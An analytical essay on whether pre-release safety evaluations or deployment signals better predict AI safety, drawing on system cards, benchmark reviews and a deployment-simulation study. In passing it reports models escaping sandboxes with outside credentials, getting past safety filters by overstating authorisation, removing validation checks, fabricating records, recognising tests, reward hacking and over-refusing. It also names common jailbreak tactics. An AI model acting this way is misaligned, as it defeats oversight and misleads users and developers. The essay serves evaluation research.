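# Do safety tests before release or signals from real use better predict how safe an AI system is in deployment?

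## Safety tests before release and the signals that come from use

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce writing and computer code and, increasingly, to take actions on a computer. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on them. At least 700 million people use the leading systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped produce.

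Developers judge whether a new model is safe to release largely by running pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests of its behaviour or abilities. After release, they also have deployment signals, which are anything measured in real use, such as records of what the model did, complaints, ratings, reports of abuse, and counts of the people who come back or leave. People who build, buy and regulate these systems disagree about which better predicts how safely a system will behave in the months after its release.

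Neither safety tests before release nor signals from use measure safety directly. In a post on measuring alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), OpenAI conceded that nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet, so the company relies on proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the thing one cares about. OpenAI was referring to its tests and its observations in constrained settings, but star ratings and counts of returning customers are also proxies.

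### What developers test before release

A developer usually publishes its test results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available, while Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted customers. Anthropic has since replaced both with version 5.2. It ran most of the 5.1 evaluations itself and brought in outside testers for some.

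The simplest evaluation uses a fixed set of prompts. Testers collect requests for dangerous instructions, abuse or misinformation, send each one to the model and grade the answers against written criteria, often using another model as the grader. Because the set stays the same, a developer can run it on every new version to see whether an old problem has returned.

Deliberately difficult test prompts expose a model's weaknesses but do not show how often ordinary users will run into them. Estimating that frequency requires prompts that resemble real traffic. In the system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI started from the mix of conversations that people had held with an earlier model and estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, before accounting for any other safeguards. At that rate, about 47 in every 100,000 outputs would violate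 the policy, a tiny share that still amounts to many messages for a popular chatbot.

Developers use refusal tests to count how often a model declines a set of prompts. Anthropic pointed out in a November 2026 paper, summarised by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well and still fail a person who needs a sympathetic answer and a route to human help. Developers therefore count needless refusals too. They also test whole conversations, since a user can work up to a forbidden request gradually. Anthropic gave the example of a user who seeks help with a romance scam step by step, presenting it as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner.

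Mythos 5.1 seldom refused harmless requests, and it did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in conversations of several turns. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results. Findings like these rarely decide a release, but they show where the model on its own has gotten worse and whether the product around it compensates.

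In red-teaming, people or other models try to defeat a model's safeguards with role-play, false claims of authority or repeated rewording. An attack that works is called a jailbreak. The results of such attacks helped Anthropic and OpenAI set their safeguards. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It still chose a wide safety margin for its classifiers, the separate filters that screen exchanges and block risky ones, because the model was better at hacking than earlier models. It accepted that the classifiers would block some legitimate work. For GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, OpenAI moved the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw resistance to jailbreaks decline, according to a system card summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

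OpenAI also runs a version of this search with "auditor agents", AI systems that alter a task and adapt their next attempt to the model's response. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user. A fixed set of prompts could have caught these behaviors only if someone had already thought to test for them.

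In agent scenarios, testers give the model tools and a task in a staged environment. They watch whether, while working on it, the model deletes files, exceeds its permissions or obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

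Such results sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at what the company called "staying within scope and authorization" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5 had. The lapses may well have differed in severity, but an outsider cannot work out a common cut-off from the two decisions.

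Tests of dangerous abilities measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause great harm, so testers often remove the safeguards first. Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risk has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 when it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 when it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

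OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly bars deployment of a model with a "High" dangerous ability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee has oversight. A model with a high score can therefore still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, after rating it Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and AI self-improvement.

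It is less clear how a set of scores leads to a verdict. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then goes by feel, without saying what higher number would have crossed the line, though it grants that most of the decisions turn out well. Some scores also don't support any verdict. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, one Mythos 5.1 variant with its safety training removed scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

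System cards are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, testers often evaluate a different system from the one people will use. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents than any other model compared, but the tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Second, models increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise a test. Anthropic says this makes the behaviour of the 5.2 models in real settings harder to predict.

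### What shows up in use

Real use starts before public release, because developers' own staff use new models for their work. Anthropic's monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they covered. Internal use falls between testing and production traffic, which is the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles. OpenAI warns that its internal use reflects its researchers' habits and may not carry over to other settings.

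Once a model is on the market, the signals differ in what they measure and in who can see them.

| Signal | What it measures | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour rate in production traffic | Share of real conversations or tasks in which the model breaks a rule or exceeds its instructions | The developer, as far as its monitors and privacy rules allow; a business customer, for its own product |
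| Usefulness | Whether the work got done: edits kept, code that runs, requests that need no retry | The user first; the developer from traces in the logs |
| Steerability | How reliably a user or operator can direct, correct or stop the system | The person giving the instruction; the developer from repeated corrections and ignored stop commands |
| Reliability under adversarial use | Share of real attacks that succeed | Attackers; the developer only for attacks it detects |
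| Ratings and complaints | What users say they like or dislike | The developer or business customer; the public in part, through reviews |
| Adoption | How many people or firms start to use the system | The company; outsiders roughly, from surveys and sales |
| Retention | How many are still using it after a set time | The company, and outsiders only if it publishes the figure |

Outside researchers and regulators have little access to the information in the right-hand column. Apart from incidents that become public, they mostly see what companies choose to release. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues note that people can use them outside any monitored environment, so even the developer may see nothing.

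The first row comes closest to what most people mean by safety in deployment, but it is hard to measure. According to OpenAI, monitors miss some misbehaviour, monthly changes in users and tasks make models harder to compare, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. The main advantage of real traffic is its volume. If a failure occurs at random once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 representative prompts would miss it about nine times in ten, and a tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large chatbot handles that many conversations very quickly, though a person or an automated system still has to recognise the failure.

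User ratings and retention are less direct measures of safety than a model's behaviour in real traffic. A user may rate a confident falsehood highly because he does not know it is false. A fraudster may stay with a product because it helps him, and a careful customer may leave a safe one because a rival is cheaper. Behaviour in traffic, ratings and retention are separate quantities, and whether any of them tracks the others has to be tested. The same caution applies to the number of blocked requests, which developers like to quote. In early testing of Fable 5.2 across its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. That is good evidence of less annoyance for users, but checking whether the safeguards are as robust as before requires looking at attacks.

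### Four uses of a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle in which signals from use lead to changes in the model, its safeguards or its tests, and a tighter loop is one with a shorter cycle. The term covers at least four activities, and an argument for one may not support the others.

A company can learn from real use by observation alone, without retraining anything. OpenAI's staff learned this way that an agent had disabled security alerts. A user had told it not to send Slack messages, and it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications. Investigators can also look into why such a case happened.

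Developers can also use what they see in deployment to write new tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an October update, lists an evaluation called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users". Developers can go further and give the openings of real conversations to a model they have not yet released, to see how it responds. This method, called deployment simulation, partly removes the distinction between tests and feedback, because it uses past conversations to test a model before release.

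If a developer trains a model to give answers that users rate highly, the next model will produce more of whatever earns high ratings, whether or not it is accurate. The ratings then influence the model's behaviour as well as measuring it.

Finally, a company can leave selection to the market, where products that keep their users bring in money and survive, and the others disappear. This is appealing partly because it requires no monitor and no theory of harm. But it reflects only the choices of people who pay or leave, and the victim of a scam that a chatbot helped to write is usually not one of the chatbot's customers.

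### What it would mean to predict safety

The aim is to predict something like "durable function", meaning behaviour that stays useful and safe over time, across users and under attack. This is a working definition, not an established term in the field. A first week without incident or a satisfied average user is not enough to meet it, and a system that stays safe by refusing to do anything does not qualify.

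A measurement's predictive validity is how well it forecasts the outcome it is meant to predict. For AI systems, "predicts" can mean four different things.

A test can correctly predict how models rank in deployment even if its percentages don't apply there. For example, if Mythos 5 leaves its sandbox more often than Mythos 5.2 in staged scenarios, it may also overstep more often when customers use it. But the 39% and 3.1% rates come from tasks that mostly had no permitted solution, so we shouldn't expect similar rates in ordinary office work.

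A developer about to replace one version of a model with the next cares more about whether a given kind of misbehaviour will rise or fall in use than about how models rank. This can be harder to predict, because a test that ranks ten very different models fairly well may still be wrong about the small difference between two consecutive versions.

A prediction can also be about the rate of failure, such as how many conversations in 100,000 will go wrong. OpenAI's harassment estimate is one such forecast, and anyone with access to the later traffic could check it. Ratings and complaints are poorly suited to estimating this rate because the people who send them in are not a random sample of users.

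The last sense is discovery, which means finding a kind of failure nobody had anticipated. A single complaint or an afternoon of red-teaming can do this, although neither produces a numerical estimate. A fixed prompt set is weak at discovery because its prompts usually test for failures that people already had in mind.

A model's misbehaviour rate in March will probably predict its rate in April rather well if the model, its users and its attackers stay the same, because both measure the same quantity. But this is little help in predicting the safety of a new model, which has no traffic yet, and the forecast comes after some users have been exposed to the harm. The more informative comparisons are between test results and later traffic, and between what users say or do and how the model then behaves.

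### The two claims

Bengio and colleagues make the most authoritative case against tests. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. They say that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks, but they do not say in the summary whether tests overstate or understate risk. The review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the forecasts and comparisons that developers published during 2026. Its finding also concerns only tests, so it gives no reason to think that ratings or retention predict well.

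OpenAI made an early public case for learning by release in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), in which chief executive Sam Altman set out a policy of releasing successively more powerful systems and gaining experience with each. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, was his term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) He argued that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong, which makes "planning in a vacuum very difficult", and that the best approach was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". In his view, releasing weaker systems first would let mistakes happen while the stakes were low, so that society never had only one chance to get it right. Gradual release would also give institutions time to adapt and write rules.

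The argument appeared again a year later in STVP's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), the transcript of a talk from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme. The speaker praised red-teaming and outside audits but argued that more capable models would require "an even tighter feedback loop" on how people use them and where they fail, with smaller and more frequent releases.

Both statements are more modest than the conclusion some people now draw from them, that fast feedback from users is a better guide to safety than testing. Altman's post called for independent audits before release and for public standards on when a developer should withdraw a model from use. He said OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. He expected much of the learning to be about society, including what AI systems should be allowed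 to do and how to handle bias and lost jobs. He did not claim that satisfied or loyal users are a sign of a safe model. The argument also relies on failures being visible and small enough to recover from, and it is weakest for harms that would be catastrophic the first time they happened.

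## Why a measure can part from what it stands for

Safety tests before release and signals from real use both depend on measures that track safety. Researchers in psychology, medicine and economics have long studied why measures fail to track what they stand for, and their explanations apply both to refusal scores from tests and to thumbs-up ratings from users.

### What a refusal rate measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept people take it to measure. A bathroom scale can measure weight exactly and still be a poor measure of health.

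Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. That includes whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe the harm would be, neither of which a refusal rate measures directly.

A model that refuses every question about suicide gets a perfect refusal score, but for a user in crisis "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure", as Anthropic says in a quotation in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. *How Collaboration Can Enable Action on AI and Mental Health* (Leibowicz and Saltz, 2026) made the same point eight months earlier.

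Also counting needless refusals solves only part of the problem. That count would include a model's refusal to discuss suicide statistics with a student. But for a person in crisis, refusing to answer and describing methods are both wrong. Neither count measures whether the model responded well, so someone has to judge what it wrote.

Graders have the same validity problem. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that an AI grader may pass a response containing harmful information because the response also includes a warning. The company recommends checking AI graders against human experts, but experts disagree with one another. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed a researcher who had built a mental health test and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

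How testers count refusals can also change a score substantially. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Fable 5 scored either 93.18% or 55.56%, depending on whether testers counted its refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that counting them as failures moved the model from second place to 94th.

User ratings have the same weakness. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes win rates among the measures that developers treat as signs of usefulness despite their weak link to results in deployment. A rating records a reader's reaction at one moment, often long before anyone knows whether, for example, a contract the model drafted will hold up in court.

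Tests of dangerous abilities often measure knowledge rather than practical ability. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. The tests arguably left out important physical obstacles in laboratory work. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stronger precautions, because the tests showed that the risk was plausible.

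A low score on such a test is even harder to interpret. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with a better prompt or better tools.

Developers could at least explain why they think a score indicates safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that they usually don't, especially for biological and cyber threats. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to state and defend their assumptions, such as the validity of a proxy task. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes that readers treat a safety evaluation like any other experiment and ask what the testers measured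 and what claims the measurement supports.

### What reviews of safety benchmarks found

A benchmark is a standard set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) described many existing benchmarks as limited indicators of capability or safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and showed their limits in more detail.

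Of the 210, 170 tested only for risks that their designers had defined in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of familiar risks, and two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. About two thirds used isolated exchanges of one prompt and one answer. Nearly four fifths relied mainly on a pass rate, which counts a rude remark and a usable weapon recipe as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

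Yu and colleagues also show how a pass rate can mislead when some requests are much more common than others. They multiply the share of prompts a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that involve the topic:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of self-harm prompts (97.8%) and hate and toxicity prompts (95.1%). But hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations, so the formula gives about 11 failures per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate and toxicity. The estimate is rough because it counts every answer as a failure and assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones.

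Total harm also depends on how many people use a system. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time to scenarios about suicide attempts. Yu and colleagues nevertheless estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they assumed that far more teenagers used it. The estimate is based on exposure rather than observed injuries, but it shows why a regulator can't tell from failure rates alone where the most harm will occur.

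A safety score may also be largely a measure of general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) combined many models' results on ordinary capability tests into a single score and found that results on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, closely followed it. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model. The safety score may still be accurate, since a more capable model may really make fewer factual errors, but it adds little to the capability results. By contrast, on tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked more dangerous.

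These findings about how people design benchmarks give good reasons to expect poor predictions, but the review did not compare the 210 sets of scores with harm after release. It also concerns published benchmarks, while developers use many private tests.

Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026, who described a large gap between benchmarks and practice. Those in industry said that companies judged their own systems with red-teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee did not know whether anyone had adopted the benchmark he helped build. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiry date for each set of prompts because new models would soon train on them.

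This is some evidence that practitioners find signals from use more helpful than public benchmarks, but only weak evidence that those signals predict better. The interviewers recruited five people through their own contacts and social media, and a company may prefer logs because they are recent and specific to its product. The same companies also rely on red-teaming, which can take place before release.

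### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

Doctors often can't wait years to learn whether a drug saves lives, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, something they can observe sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die. They had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and many expected the drugs to save lives.

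The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had been suppressed to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the results for 1,498 of these patients. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

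The extra beats did predict death in patients who had not taken the drugs. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways that a count of extra beats could not measure.

Two years earlier the statistician Ross Prentice had set out a criterion that excludes this kind of error, in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). It requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. In plain words, once you know a patient's surrogate reading, learning which treatment the patient received should tell you nothing more about the patient's prospects. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, the condition is:

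P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

CAST violated it. A patient with few extra beats because of a drug had worse prospects than one who simply had few extra beats.

For a language model, the treatment could be a round of safety training, the surrogate a refusal score and the outcome harm in real use. Suppose one developer raises a model's score from 90% to 98% by teaching it to recognise harmful intent, while another reaches 98% by teaching its model to decline whenever certain words appear. Attackers will soon learn to avoid those words, and the second model will refuse innocent questions that contain them. The two models have the same score but different outcomes, so the score fails Prentice's criterion.

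User ratings can fail in the same way. One version of a chatbot might gain half a star by correcting its errors, and another by praising users' ideas. Anyone who looked only at the ratings would expect both versions to be equally safe.

A proxy can therefore rank existing models well but stop predicting safety soon after a developer acts on it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic separates observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether an intervention changed its behaviour. The distinction is useful, but a causal test that measures only the refusal score would repeat the mistake doctors made before CAST.

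Few medical surrogates fully meet Prentice's criterion, but a proxy that falls short can still be useful. Proxy readings alone can't show whether a proxy meets the criterion, so developers have to compare earlier test scores or ratings with what the models went on to do. Without that comparison, a proxy can mislead them. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe how Epic's sepsis model, a hospital warning system, did well in internal validation but then missed 67% of sepsis cases. They found a similar gap between proxies and results in all 28 deployments they examined, but these were documented failures, so they can't show how often proxies fail.

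### What happens when people optimise the measure

A measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, an observation known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All four affect tests and user feedback.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example with a test | Example with user feedback |
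|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | A developer releases whichever of 20 versions did best on a small test | A company keeps the version with the best ratings in one week |
| Extremal | The link between measure and goal breaks at extreme values | More refusals reduce harm until the model refuses people who need help | Frequent visits suggest usefulness until a user can no longer stop |
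| Causal | Someone raises the measure by a route that does not affect the goal | A developer trains the model on the test's own prompts | A company asks for ratings only after successful tasks |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A model behaves well because it recognises the test | Fraudsters give high ratings to answers that help them |

The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose half the variation in scores between versions reflects real differences and half is noise, and both follow a bell curve. About half of the top-scoring version's lead over the average version will then disappear in use. The top scorer will still tend to be better than average, and a second test that played no part in the selection will show roughly how much of its lead is real. With the other three variants, the top scorer may be worse than the version it replaces.

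Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of increasing optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers who train a chatbot on human preferences usually start by building a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. Asking people to judge every step would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human judges with a large reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised a language model to score well on each one.

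As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and eventually fell. Their formulas for the gold score use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in this case the distribution of the model's answers. If the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best, the gold score is approximately:

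R(d) = d(α − βd)

If the developers use reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula becomes:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With a larger α, early optimisation brings more real improvement, and with a larger β, that improvement ends sooner. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the peak is at d = 2.5. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, just short of that peak. In the second formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

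A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell where the peak is. Because the experiment used a model in place of human judges, it is better evidence for the general shape of the curve than for the exact numbers to expect with real users.

The same danger exists outside reward models. A team that keeps retraining its model until it passes a release test is optimising against the test, even if it never trains on the test's prompts. A company that adjusts its chatbot every week to improve ratings is optimising against its users' approval, which is one route to reward hacking. Faster updates correct mistakes sooner, but if the signal is a poor proxy, the developer also sooner passes the point after which better scores come with worse real results.

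### What a clean test and two complaints can tell a developer

Even a valid measure that nobody has optimised may rest on too few observations. Suppose a model fails at a rate p, and testers run n independent prompts that represent real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a service with 10 million turns a month would have 30,000 failures a month. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need 3 million prompts without a failure.

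This calculation relies on generous assumptions. If the grader notices only half the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6%. If the 1,000 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 100 situations, the test may be equivalent to little more than 100 independent trials, and the bound is then close to 3%. If the model behaves differently because it detects the test, the bound does not apply to real use. Forecasting methods can extrapolate to rarer failures, but they require extra assumptions.

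Users run millions of trials, but complaints can miss most failures because users notice only some of them and report even fewer. Suppose a chatbot fails 1,000 times in 10 million turns. If users notice 20% of the failures, or 200, and report 1% of those, the company receives two reports on average. If reports arrive independently, there is about a 14% chance that it receives none.

The count is also hard to interpret. Suppose the next version fails twice as often, but its errors are more convincing and users notice only 5% of them. The company should then expect one complaint from 2,000 failures. That is half as many complaints as before, so a manager who tracked complaints would conclude that the new version was safer.

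Both sets of proportions are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. The number of complaints depends on the failure rate, how easily people notice failures and whether they report them. A company that doesn't know how often people notice and report failures can't work out the failure rate from the number of complaints.

It could learn more by reading a random sample of the traffic. In 30,000 turns from the first chatbot, reviewers would expect to find three failures if they could recognise them. Although that sample is only 0.3% of the traffic, it allows a direct estimate of the failure rate, which the two complaints do not. Both the sample and the complaints come from deployment, but only the complaints depend on what users notice.

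### When user feedback can work

The number of reports that help a company fix a problem is roughly the number of turns multiplied by the failure rate, the share of failures that users notice, the share of those they report, and the share of reports the company can trace to a cause. If any of these is close to zero, the number of useful reports will be too.

User complaints reveal a failure quickly only if it is frequent. If a coding assistant writes programs that crash, it will do so many times a day, and its developer will soon hear about it. A failure that occurs once in 10 million turns may produce no complaint for years.

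They also have to be visible to the user. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research in which nearly 40% of the solutions from a coding assistant contained security vulnerabilities. A programmer can see at once that a program doesn't run, but a program with a security hole may run perfectly until somebody attacks it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many serious failures look like ordinary work, so people come to accept them. Each satisfactory experience encourages users to rely on the system more, and severe failures may be too rare to restore their caution. If so, users become less likely to notice failures as they get used to a product. The paper offers this as a framework and does not measure it.

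Someone must also be able to trace the failure to its cause. An AI agent that sends a payment to the wrong account may have misread its instructions, retrieved an outdated document or obeyed text that an attacker hid in an email. Kasneci and Kasneci add that a system with long-term memory can store false information in one session and use it much later in another. The user then complains about the second session, where nothing unusual happened. A person who loses money to a scam may not know that a chatbot was involved.

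Finally, the harm must be recoverable, because the company learns of it only afterward. In the first example above, users sent one report for every 500 failures, so a company that waits for three similar reports before investigating would start after about 1,500 failures. Most people would accept 1,500 badly formatted tables, but few would accept 1,500 emptied bank accounts. The company could reduce the number by making problems easier to report, but at least one failure must happen before anyone can report it.

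The first three conditions also limit tests. A failure must be frequent enough to appear in the sample, visible to the grader and attributable to the model, since a fault in the test environment can look like misbehaviour by the model. The main advantage of a test is that a failure in an isolated environment should harm nobody, though there are exceptions. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access, in response to its own incidents. A model that gets out of the test environment may be less restrained than the released product if testers have removed its safeguards.

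### Learning by release, and failures with no second try

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on context that the model doesn't have. The same persuasive email to a company's staff could come from its personnel department or from a thief who wants their passwords, so no test of the model alone can settle whether writing it is safe. Much of the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters.

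Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that because nobody can foresee every harm, societies should invest in resilience, the capacity to notice harm, limit it and recover. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, which would leave time to learn from mistakes while the most dangerous uses were still rare.

The argument about context is a convincing criticism of tests that cover only the model, but it gives weaker support to the idea that users are the best judges of safety. In this example, the user is the thief, and he is satisfied. The information that matters comes from the staff who received the email and whoever investigates the theft, and a chatbot's developer may not hear from either.

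The argument about time depends on how fast AI spreads. Developers replace their models several times a year, while a regulator or a hospital may need much longer to change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI for high-stakes work far more slowly than developers release it. Where that is true, institutions have time to adapt. Slow adoption offers less protection against attackers, who don't need approval to use a new tool.

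Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects to any plan that relies on correcting mistakes afterwards. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that developers must align an AI system correctly on the first "critical try", when a system is first powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. If they fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would require, is less absolute and predicts that recovery from major errors will become unlikely at a late stage, when broadly superhuman models act in high-stakes settings faster than people can follow.

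Yudkowsky's argument counts against tests too. Testers can examine a very powerful system only where it cannot do much damage, and its good behaviour there is a proxy for how it will behave once it can. He expects some of the most serious problems to appear only at that point. User satisfaction would not help either, because a system seeking more influence would have good reason to keep its users happy.

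Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Eliezer Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano rejects the second claim because researchers can study deception or reward hacking in weaker systems, where mistakes are survivable, and use what they learn on stronger ones.

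His reply is persuasive for problems that appear in some form in weaker systems, and it gives developers a reason to look for those problems in weaker systems, both in tests and in use. It doesn't help with a failure that has no milder version. The disagreement is about how well a model's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another, where it has more power and more to gain. Studying present models can't settle this for much more powerful ones, but developers can check how well present models' behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use.

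## Forecasts of misbehaviour checked after release

OpenAI has run this kind of check on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new versions of the model behind ChatGPT would misbehave, then measured the rate of misbehaviour in production traffic after release. They scored both forecasts from tests and a forecast from past use against that rate.

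### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation, the replaying of real conversations with an unreleased model, has five steps.

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
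4. The researchers add any important finds to their list and fix the instructions for an AI grader, which looks for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the same grader reads real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a student asked GPT-5.2 three questions about a history essay. The simulation might keep the conversation up to the third question and have GPT-5.4 answer it, but it would not capture how the student would have reacted to the new answer. The team tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

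The replayed conversations look natural to a model, and a detector mistook them for tests about as rarely as it did real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex and traffic from other companies' software, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

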